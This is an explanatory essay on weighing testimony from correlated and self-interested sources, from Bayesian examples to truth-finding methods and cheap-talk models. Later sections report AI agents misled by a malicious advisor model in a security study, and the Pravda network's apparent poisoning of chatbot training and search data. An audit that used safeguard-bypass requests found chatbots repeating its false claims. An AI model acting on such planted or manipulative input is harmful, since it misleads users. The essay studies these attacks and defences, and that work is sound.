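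Extra repetitions do help if people sometimes garble what they hear. If each passer-by has a one in ten chance of reversing the driver's report, hearing "closed" from one of them should raise the newcomer's credence to 0.42, and hearing it from two should raise it to 0.49. More passers-by can make the newcomer surer of what the driver said, but they can't raise the credence above 0.5, because the driver may be wrong.

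Suppose a cyclist, also right 80% of the time, has looked at the bridge separately and says it is closed. The newcomer now has evidence from two observations, so their credence should rise to 0.8. If the driver and the cyclist had both read the same electronic sign, both reports would again come from one source.

The newcomer often won't know whether two reports have a common origin, but can allow for this uncertainty. If there is an even chance that the cyclist was only repeating the driver, the probability of hearing "closed" from both is 0.72 if the bridge is closed and 0.12 if it is open. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, and the newcomer's credence that the bridge is closed should be 0.6, between the 0.5 warranted by one observation and the 0.8 warranted by two. The same reasoning applies to a claim repeated on thousands of web pages, whether they are in a training set or among retrieved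 documents. A language model that treated every copy as independent evidence would be badly overconfident.

### Can the same source be worth asking twice?

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found an apparent exception to the rule that varied evidence is stronger, using their model of sources that are either reliable or guessing. Suppose the newcomer thinks that only one electronic sign in five works, and that a broken sign shows "closed" at random a fifth of the time. One reading of "closed" raises the newcomer's credence from 0.2 to 0.36. A second "closed" reading raises it to 0.56 if it comes from a different sign, but to 0.64 if it comes from the same one.

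The newcomer learns more from the same sign here because a broken one would probably have changed its reading. A second "closed" is therefore good evidence that the sign works, in which case both readings are right. With two signs, either could be broken. If r is the newcomer's trust in each sign and a is the probability that a broken one shows "closed", checking the same sign again is better whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than 0.5. This happens when the newcomer trusts the signs very little and would not expect a broken one to show "closed". With r and a both at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, two different signs are better.

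Claveau objects that few unreliable sources behave like this. An economist who calculates a statistic twice from the same data with the same software will get the same result, even if the data have nothing to do with the question. If the broken sign is stuck on one display, the newcomer learns nothing from its second reading and credence stays at 0.36, whereas a second sign still raises it to 0.56. When sources have a constant bias, repeated reports from one source count only once, so a separate source is always better.

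Even so, the rule has exceptions. When Claveau allowed sources to be partly independent, he found that greater independence could sometimes weaken the evidence, though only when the learner's trust in each source was below 0.18. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found exceptions with more trustworthy sources. In an example that fits their numbers, each of two blood markers appears in a third of patients with a disease but in only 1% of healthy people. A doctor thinks it 50% likely that a patient has the disease and trusts a laboratory at 0.75. If the laboratory reports one marker, the doctor's credence rises to 0.79. If it also reports the other, credence falls to 0.67. Even sick patients seldom have both markers, so the doctor should begin to suspect that the laboratory reports everything as positive. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the value of varied evidence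 is at best a rule of thumb.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Someone who doubts one language model's answer can ask several others. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers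 knew of no public connection between them.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the effective number of independent models was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority of independent models with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Weighting the models by accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 percentage points, because weighting doesn't remove shared mistakes.

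Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these shared errors may be reasonable readings. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

The strongest models don't seem to be more independent than weaker ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten less accurate judges, built from five smaller models with two prompts each, were worth about 3.5. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions.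 It puts the usual correlation for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3.

A majority vote among models can therefore do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if a common factor correlates the models' errors, the majority's error rate stays above zero however many models vote.

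Panels do better when there are many ways to be wrong. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had the model Qwen3-235B produce 12 solutions to each of 30 problems in a mathematics competition. Its most common answer was right on 11 problems (36.7%). The answer favoured by a panel that also included DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 was right on 17 (56.7%). On graduate-level science questions, the panel's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

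As with the lottery witnesses, the value of agreement depends on how many wrong answers are possible. Models working out a number can reach many different wrong answers, so they seldom make the same mistake, while models choosing from a list have few wrong answers available. Liu found that the whole panel never agreed on the same wrong answer in the competition problems, but did so on 3% of the science questions and 14% of a set of general-knowledge questions with up to ten options. Agreement between models is therefore much better evidence for an unusual number than for a multiple-choice option.

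Choosing models that differ more may also help, but whether they come from different companies is a poor guide to how much they differ. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, because the smaller models were much less accurate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how much one model's text helps a compression program shorten another's, after allowing for how often each character appears. Pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs that differed least. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers predicted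 almost none of this excess agreement. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a panel more accurate.

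## Can agreement among sources show which of them are reliable?

When the first stranger said that the bridge was closed, the newcomer's trust in that stranger fell from 0.50 to 0.29, because the report was surprising. Suppose two more strangers now say the same. Before they speak, the newcomer trusts each of them at 0.50, and still expects a guesser to say "closed" half the time. The reports are conditionally independent, meaning that given the true state of the bridge, what one stranger says gives no clue to what the others say.

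| Strangers who have said "closed" | Credence that the bridge is closed | Trust in the first stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, each report again multiplies the odds of a closure by 3.

The learner's trust in the first stranger recovers even though that stranger has said nothing more. If the bridge is open, the first stranger must have been guessing. If it is closed, the stranger either knew or guessed luckily, and knowing is twice as likely. Trust is therefore two thirds of the learner's credence that the bridge is closed, and it can never exceed two thirds, however many people agree, because a correct answer might still have been a lucky guess.

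Madsen and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 100 people, to see whether people revise their trust in this way. Participants read that the chance of a British stock market crash within six months has historically been 5%, though in the first experiment they put it at 32% on average. They rated the reliability of economists at 0.60. Three economists then announced in turn that they were completely certain of a crash. Trust in the first economist fell after the first announcement and rose again after the other two. Trust rose only slightly when three biologists predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow, which participants already expected. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, had found the same fall and recovery in an earlier group of 100 people.

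Participants then learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and held the same theories. They became less confident of a crash and trusted the economists less, especially if the school had a bad reputation. In the second experiment, both ratings fell even though participants heard nothing about the school's reputation. Neither rating fell among participants who heard that the economists had attended different schools.

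The participants were reasonable to become less confident of a crash. If the newcomer learns that the three strangers at the bridge are either all reliable or all guessing, the newcomer's credence in a closure should fall from 0.87 to 0.69. But trust in the strangers should rise slightly, from 0.58 to 0.62, because three guessers would seldom all say "closed". Trust should fall instead if guessers nearly always say "closed". The participants had no information about how an unreliable economist would answer, so their loss of trust supports the model less than their loss of confidence does.

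### Agreement among sources with no credibility

The newcomer expected strangers to do better than chance before any of them spoke. Philosophers have argued over whether agreement could support a claim without that expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes C. I. Lewis, who wrote in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story is probably true, because there are so many false stories each could have told instead. Lewis thought each witness still needed a little initial credibility, but Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that independent witnesses needed none.

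Michael Huemer proved Lewis right, and Erik Olsson later gave a more general proof. A report from a witness with no credibility doesn't change the probability of its content, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The likelihood ratios of conditionally independent reports multiply, so the combined ratio is still 1 however many such witnesses agree.

This can be hard to accept. In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche imagines a crime with ten equally likely suspects. Twenty witnesses, each as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, all name Smith without having spoken to each other. It seems almost certain that Smith did it.

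Smith's guilt is almost certain, but only because these witnesses have some credibility. If he were guilty, each would name him with probability 1/2. If he were innocent, a witness would name him only if she lied and picked him from the nine innocent people, which has probability 1/18. One witness raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.9. To have no credibility, a witness would have to be nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth. She would then name Smith one time in ten whether or not he was guilty, and twenty such witnesses would leave the probability at 0.1.

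Huemer later decided that the proof defines independence and lack of credibility too strictly. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that the result does not apply when witnesses also agree on incidental details. If two strangers both mention a yellow crane blocking the bridge, they have probably both seen it. But if they say only that the bridge is closed, the result holds, and a newcomer who gives them no credibility at the start will learn nothing from their agreement.

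### Working out accuracy from agreement

Sources usually make more than one claim, so a learner can count how often each pair agrees. With three sources, these counts are enough to work out how accurate each one is without checking any answers. The method requires that, given the true answer, an error by one source doesn't make errors by the others more or less likely. Each source must also be as accurate about open bridges as about closed ones.

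Suppose that the three sources are right with probabilities p1, p2 and p3. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

Let c12 be twice this agreement rate minus 1. Multiplying out the brackets gives

c12 = (2p1 − 1)(2p2 − 1).

The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for a source that guesses and 1 for a source that is always right. The other two pairs give similar equations for c13 and c23. Multiplying c12 by c13 and dividing by c23 cancels everything about the second and third sources, leaving

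(2p1 − 1)² = c12c13 / c23.

Suppose that the first and second strangers agree on 74% of bridges, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then c12 is 0.48, c13 is 0.32 and c23 is 0.24. For the first stranger, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 is 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so the first stranger is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. Two strangers would not have been enough, because an agreement rate of 74% also fits two people who are each right about 85% of the time.

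*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this identity to combine noisy labels for training machine-learning systems. The labels come from sources such as crowd workers and simple programs. One such program might mark a piece of television news as an interview with Bernie Sanders if his name appears in the captions. The method calculates each source's accuracy from many different trios and takes the mean or median of the results. On simpler tasks, it was on average 170 times faster than earlier methods and produced labels that were at least as good.

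The square root leaves an ambiguity, because three strangers who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as three who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the third stranger often contradicted the other two, the newcomer could tell that either the third was worse than chance or the other two were, but not which. Agreement can sort sources into two groups, but the learner needs some other reason to believe that a particular group is better than chance. Fu and colleagues assume that their sources are better than chance on average, while *Embroid* (2023) assumes that every source is.

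A few checks can replace this assumption. The newcomer knows that the first stranger is right either 90% or 10% of the time, so one statement found to be correct favours the 90% figure by 9 to 1, and two favour it by 81 to 1. The same checks also settle how reliable the other two strangers are, without the newcomer having to check any of their statements.

The formula needs a lot of data, especially when some sources are close to guessing. If the strangers described only 100 bridges, the second and third might easily agree on 57 instead of 62. The formula would then give the first stranger an impossible accuracy of 102%.

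### Estimating the answers and the accuracies together

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more general method, intended for medical records in which several clinicians had given different answers about the same patient. It estimates the true answers and the sources' accuracies in turn:

1. Guess the answer to every question, for example by taking the majority's answer.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and work out how often each source is right.
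3. Use those accuracies and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible answer to every question.
4. Return to step 2, now counting each statement as correct to the degree that it is probably correct, and continue until the figures stop changing.

As in the belief-based method for a single source, each statement counts partly as a success and partly as a failure, but here the proportions also depend on the other sources.

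The newcomer can try this on the same three strangers, assuming for simplicity that half the bridges are closed. Out of 1,000 bridges, all three strangers agree on about 510. The first disagrees with the other two on 110, the second on 150 and the third on 230. Judged against the majority's answers, the strangers appear to be right 89%, 85% and 77% of the time. These figures are too high for the two weaker strangers, because each stranger helps to form the majority they are judged against, and that majority is wrong on about 98 bridges. One round of steps 3 and 4 changes the estimates to 88%, 82% and 72%, and further rounds bring them to 90%, 80% and 70%.

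When the first stranger disagrees with both of the others, the newcomer should now be 49% confident in the first stranger's answer, which a majority vote would have rejected. But if the newcomer had begun by assuming that the strangers were usually wrong, the same steps would have led to estimated accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%.

Dawid and Skene's full method lets each source have different accuracies for open and closed bridges. With three strangers, that makes six unknown accuracies, and the proportion of closed bridges is a seventh unknown. Three strangers can answer "open" or "closed" in eight combinations. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 1, so seven of them are independent, which is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns.

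### Finding the truth on the web

Computer scientists have applied the same idea to websites that contradict each other. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, collected data in 2011 from 55 websites about shares and 38 about flights. The sites gave more than one value for 70% of the items, although the researchers had expected the data to be fairly clean. Some disagreements came from ambiguities, such as whether a flight departs when it leaves the gate or when it takes off. Others came from old data. One share site had stopped updating more than a month earlier and was right only 6% of the time.

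Choosing the most common value gave the right answer for 90.8% of share items and 86.4% of flight items. Methods that estimated how trustworthy each site was found the correct value for 96% of items on average. One of them, an early system from 2007 called TruthFinder, also treats a site's value as partial support for similar values. No method was consistently the best, and a method could do worse than simple voting if its estimates of trustworthiness were poor. The researchers had to judge accuracy against other websites, using three airlines' own sites for flights and a vote among five popular financial sites for shares.

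A question about flight times has many possible wrong answers, so independent sites that were usually wrong would seldom agree. Agreement among independent sites therefore helps a learner tell good sources from bad ones.

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) tried this approach on a much larger scale. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion three-part statements, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", from more than 2 billion web pages. Far more errors came from the programs misreading pages than from the pages themselves, so a method that ignored misreadings could have blamed an accurate website for a program's mistake.

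Dong and colleagues therefore estimated the accuracy of both the programs and the pages. In their example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. Five programs read these six pages and two pages that don't mention his nationality, producing 12 readings of each nationality, so a simple count would be tied. But three of the programs mostly agree, so the model treats many of the "Kenya" readings from the other two as mistakes.

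The system produced trustworthiness scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. The researchers checked ten statements from each of 100 websites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their statements were trivial or off-topic, or because the programs had extracted them incorrectly. Only 20 of the 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. This is good evidence that PageRank measures something other than accuracy, although checking only high-scoring sites can't show how many accurate sites received low trustworthiness scores.

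When the researchers set each site's initial accuracy by comparing its statements with Freebase, a public database of facts, the average squared error in judging statements fell from 0.105 to 0.054. They also measured the error against Freebase, which probably exaggerates the improvement.

### How copying misleads the estimates

All of these methods treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, so copying can make their estimates badly wrong. Suppose a bus driver is right about bridges 90% of the time, and two passers-by both repeat a website that is right 60% of the time. The passers-by always agree with each other, and each agrees with the driver 58% of the time. From these rates, the three-source identity gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for each passer-by and only 58% for the driver, because it in effect treats the website's answers as correct.

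Adding independent sources doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose there are three independent sources and three people who copy the website. For any one copier, seven of the ten possible trios include another copier, and each of those seven gives the copier an estimated accuracy of 100%, so the median estimate is still 100%. Fu and colleagues avoid this by using only trios of independent sources, but this requires knowing or estimating which sources are independent.

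Shared mistakes are the best clue that one site is copying another. Two independent sites will often give the same correct value, since there is only one, but they should rarely give the same false value. Suppose that two sites are each right 80% of the time and that there are ten equally likely false values for each item. They will give the same false value for 0.4% of items if they are independent, and for 20% if one copies everything from the other. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 50, while each shared correct value multiplies them by only 1.25.

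Using this clue requires knowing which values are false, which is what the learner was trying to find out. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes a procedure that starts with a default estimate of how likely copying is and refines it as evidence from shared values comes in. According to *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), faster algorithms can do this for thousands of sources in seconds on one server. But Dong and colleagues still considered copy detection an unsolved problem for billions of web sources.

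Li and colleagues' data show how much a learner can gain from finding the copies. They identified five groups of flight sites that shared data, partly by noticing that some sites displayed another site's logo or embedded its search form. Sites in the two largest groups were right only 71% and 53% of the time. When the researchers kept one site from each group, the most common value was right 92.7% of the time, up from 86.4%. Among the stock sites, 11 took their data from one company that was right 92% of the time. Removing those copies and one other duplicate raised accuracy only from 90.8% to 92.3%, since most of the copied values were correct.

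Sites can also share mistakes without copying. Several flight sites might independently report take-off times as departure times, and a detector could wrongly conclude that they copied each other. The learner would still be right not to count their shared mistake several times.

### When an informed minority is right

Even when people don't copy each other, most of them may be wrong for the same reason. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is the state's best-known city, and fewer know that the capital is Harrisburg. A learner who asked everyone many questions might find out who knows the most about state capitals, but *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that needs only one question.

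One method is to ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, when people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, those who think it is expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be in the minority. On average, people overestimate how many will say yes, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no", which is correct.

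Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and that 90% would say yes if it were and 60% would say yes if it weren't. They know these percentages but not which case is real, and they initially consider the two equally likely. Someone inclined to say yes should then think there is a 60% chance that Philadelphia is the capital, and expect 78% of people to say yes. Someone inclined to say no should think there is a 20% chance, and expect 66% to say yes. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% say yes, and the average prediction is 73%. Yes wins the majority but gets a smaller share of the vote than people predicted.

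Asking people how confident they are would not always be enough to identify the right answer. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions and show that, on each, two thirds of ideal reasoners say yes with 67% confidence and one third say no with 83% confidence. The right answer is no to one question and yes to the other, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

They tested the method on 490 items. Three groups answered questions about the 50 state capitals, and others answered general-knowledge questions, diagnosed skin lesions or estimated the prices of artworks. Across all items, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so left little room for surprise.

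The artworks show how a majority can be less accurate than its average member. Art professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so they hesitated to call a work expensive. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly putting it above $30,000, while the majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method put a work in the higher category if about 25% of the votes supported it.

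The method can also let a misinformed minority win. Suppose that 5% of people believe the moon landings were fake, but the public expects only 2% to say so. "Fake" would be the surprisingly popular answer. Prelec and colleagues' proof assumes that people understand how common each answer would be if it were true and if it were false, but here the public has underestimated how many people believe a rumour. The method also needs predictions about other people's answers. A newcomer could ask passers-by for these, but few web pages include them.

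## What changes when a source gains from being believed?

A source's past error rate is a good guide to the accuracy of its next statement only if the source keeps choosing its statements in the same way. A source that wants something from the learner may change how it chooses them.

Suppose a bus driver has been right about the bridge 90% of the time, both when it was open and when it was closed. When the driver says "closed", a newcomer with a prior of 0.2 should raise their credence in a closure to 0.69. The driver then buys a share in the ferry, which gets more passengers when people think the bridge is closed, and starts saying "closed" on half the evenings when it is open. The likelihood ratio of "closed" falls from 9 to 1.8, so the newcomer's credence should now rise only to 0.31, but the newcomer can't detect the change from the driver's old record. The likelihood ratio of "open"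 falls less, from 9 to 5, because the driver has no reason to say "open" falsely.

A source can also mislead without saying anything false. Suppose good glue passes a certain test 70% of the time and bad glue passes it 30% of the time. A company tests its glue ten times and gets five passes and five failures, which together are no evidence either way. It publishes only the passes. A reader who thinks those were the only tests will multiply the odds that the glue is good by about 69. Every published result is true, so anyone who checked them would give the company a perfect record for accuracy.

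### Messages that cost nothing

A learner who knows a source's motive can try to correct for it, but the source can anticipate the correction. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information such a source can still convey. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver needs for a decision. The sender can send any message without penalty and the receiver can't check it, but both sides know how far their interests differ.

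In the standard example, the state is a number t that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to take an action equal to t, while the sender wants the action to be t + b, and each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the one they prefer. For instance, a builder inspects a bridge and tells the council what share of its budget the repairs need. The builder always wants the council to spend a share 0.1 higher than that.

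The builder can't credibly give exact figures. If the council believed them, the builder would add 0.1 to each one. If the council subtracted 0.1, the builder would add 0.2, and so on. But a vaguer message can be honest. Suppose the builder says only "low" or "high", meaning that the bridge needs less or more than some amount x. The council then spends the middle of the range, which is x/2 after "low" and (1 + x)/2 after "high". The builder has no reason to lie if, when the bridge needs exactly x, the amount the builder wants is halfway between these two:

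x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = ½ − 2b.

When b is 0.1, the split is at 0.3, and the council spends 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". If the bridge needs 0.25, the builder wants the council to spend 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the builder truthfully says "low".

In general, n different messages can carry information only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1. A bias of 0.1 allows at most two messages, and a bias of 0.01 allows at most seven. At a bias of 0.25 or more, no message carries any information, because the builder would say "high" whatever the bridge needed.

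The council's average squared error is 0.083 without advice and 0.031 with the two messages. It would be 0.01 if the council let the builder decide, since the builder would overspend by exactly 0.1 each time. The council's second-guessing therefore causes more error than the builder's bias would. But once the council hears an exact figure, it will want to subtract 0.1, and the builder knows this.

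These figures are the best the two can do. Another stable outcome always exists, in which the builder talks at random and the council ignores the builder, because neither could gain by changing alone. In the model, the council also knows the size of the bias, whereas someone reading an unfamiliar website may not even know which way the site is biased.

### A good record as an investment

A source that will deal with the learner again has a reason to be honest, because the learner will trust it less after discovering a lie. It also has a reason to build trust before telling an important lie. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel modelled a learner who doesn't know whether a source is a friend or an enemy. In his model, an enemy may tell the truth for a long time so that the learner will believe it when more is at stake.

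Suppose that 80% of new sellers on a website are honest and always deliver. Another 15% are careless and fail to deliver one order in five. The other 5% are swindlers who deliver every cheap item until somebody orders an expensive one, then keep the money. A seller has completed 50 cheap sales without a failure. This almost rules out carelessness but doesn't distinguish an honest seller from a swindler. The probability that the seller is a swindler has risen from 5% to 5.9%. A buyer who simply counted successes, starting from the Beta(2, 1) distribution used earlier, would put the risk of non-delivery at 1.9% however expensive the order was.

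The buyer should also consider what the seller would lose by cheating. If the seller makes a profit of $5 on each sale and expects 200 more sales, a good reputation is worth about $1,000. The seller would lose money overall by stealing $10 but come out ahead by stealing $5,000. Fifty cheap sales are therefore good evidence that the seller will honor a $10 order, but poor evidence that they will honor a $5,000 one. A reputation is worth less to a seller who is about to retire or can easily start again under another name.

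Earlier methods assumed that a source is about as reliable on claims the learner can't check as on those it can. A strategic source deliberately violates that assumption. A website could report sport and weather accurately for years, then publish a false story the day before an election.

### Choosing between rival experts

In the same 2001 paper that imagined the guru and his followers, Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence:

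- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' assessments of the two, including their formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records.

A source that wants people to believe it can try to imitate the signs of a reliable one. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, for example, presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, founded it in 2021, and the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) describes how the foundation makes its material attractive to language models, based on research Miller led at the British think tank Demos.

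Novices often can't judge an expert's premises, but Goldman thought they could sometimes notice that one expert answers objections and the other doesn't. But a skilled speaker can prepare answers in advance, and Asher and Hunter's climate denier always has another. Miller found that the Foundation's pages contained many statistics and few expressions of doubt, so they looked well supported to a reader who didn't check the figures.

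Agreement is also easy to fake. Chatbots cited the Foundation's material through 437 different links, on a group of sites that reinforced one another. A learner who counted sources by origin would treat all of these as one, but would first have to discover that they were connected.

Credentials are harder to fake if the learner confirms them with the issuer. The Foundation could call itself a human rights group, but it couldn't remove itself from the sanctions lists. The learner still has to judge the issuer, though, because a dishonest source can set up an institute to award its credentials.

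Evidence of a motive is a good reason for caution, but finding none is weak evidence of honesty when motives are easy to hide. A source can also invent a motive for its rival, for example by claiming that someone is paying a critic.

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but can see whether it happens when the astronomer predicted. Faking such a record is usually hard because the predictions have to be right, but it's easy if nobody sees all of them. A swindler could tell half of 1,024 people that a share will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeat this each week with only those who received the correct prediction. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct predictions in a row. A record is good protection against this only if it includes every prediction the source made.

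Signals that are easy to fake are poor evidence. If 90% of real human rights groups and 80% of fake ones have a professional website full of statistics, seeing such a website multiplies the odds that a group is real by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. As imitation becomes easier, the ratio approaches 1.

### Do language models allow for motive?

Language models can take a source's incentives into account, at least in simple experiments. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that models could discount motivated testimony as well as an ideal reasoner would in controlled settings. The models did worse with more realistic material, such as online advertisements.

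Robinson and colleagues tested whether AI agents show the kind of vigilance that Sperber's group attributes to people. In four tasks, the agent had to follow links between websites to find a safe download of a video game and avoid a virus. In ten more, it had to choose the best of four listings for something like a car or a phone while avoiding a real scam. In the last ten, it had to choose which of four proposed code changes would fix a security flaw. The six models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8.

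Another model, GPT-5, acted as an outside advisor that knew the right answer and had been told either to help the agent or to mislead it. The agents succeeded about 71% of the time without advice, 91% with helpful advice, and 31% with malicious advice. Malicious advice reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's success rate the least, by an average of 28 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's the most, by 48. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell 75 points on the website tasks but 10 on the code tasks. Agents that did well alone were not clearly better at resisting bad advice.

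The researchers then asked the agents to rate the advised actions from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal). The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice, so the agents could often tell the difference when asked. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents were able to judge the advisor's plans but trusted it naively. That seems right, although asking for ratings may have made the agents think harder. The results for individual models are also rough because there were only 24 tasks.

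Adding a warning that the advice might be manipulative raised success under malicious advice to about 49%. A "vigilance harness" raised it to 67%. The harness separately asks the model what the advisor wants it to do, how good that action would be (a rating, v), and what it would do without advice. The model doesn't see the advisor's words when it answers the last two questions. Trust in the advisor starts at 0.5. After one piece of advice, it becomes 0.5 + v²/4 if the rating is positive and 0.5 − v²/4 if it is negative. The harness overrules the model's own choice only if trust exceeds the model's estimated success rate without advice.

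This condition is hard to meet, since an agent that succeeds 70% of the time alone will follow a single piece of advice it disagrees with only if it rates the advised action above 0.89. The harness therefore also made agents reject a lot of good advice, and success with a helpful advisor fell from 91% to 74%. Agents using the harness performed about as well as agents with no advisor. On these figures, agents do better without the harness only if more than about two thirds of their advisors are helpful.

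### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

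Hardly anybody seems to read the network's articles. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and its accounts on X averaged 23 followers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, therefore suspected that the network was writing for machines, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The articles might enter the text on which developers train language models, or a chatbot's search might retrieve them. This suspicion is reasonable, but the network could also simply be bad at attracting readers.

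NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it asked a neutral question, asked a question that assumed the claim was true, and made a request designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had not banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, but when asked why he had, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons.

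Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate than NewsGuard's. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), closer to the 12% in NewsGuard's audit, but only four of those answers used the sites to support a false claim.

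The audits therefore disagree much more about how often chatbots repeated falsehoods than about how often they cited the network, partly because they scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard also wrote a third of its requests to elicit falsehoods, which raises the rate but is a fair test of what a propagandist could get a chatbot to write.

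The choice of questions can't explain the whole difference between the two results. Five of the 13 questions in the academic audit came from NewsGuard's report, and these produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had been among them, the rate would have been only 13%. The choice of chatbots may matter too. NewsGuard had tested products under all four names, but it didn't publish separate results, so outsiders can't tell whether the other six were worse. Companies also had more than six weeks to make changes between NewsGuard's report and the academic audit.

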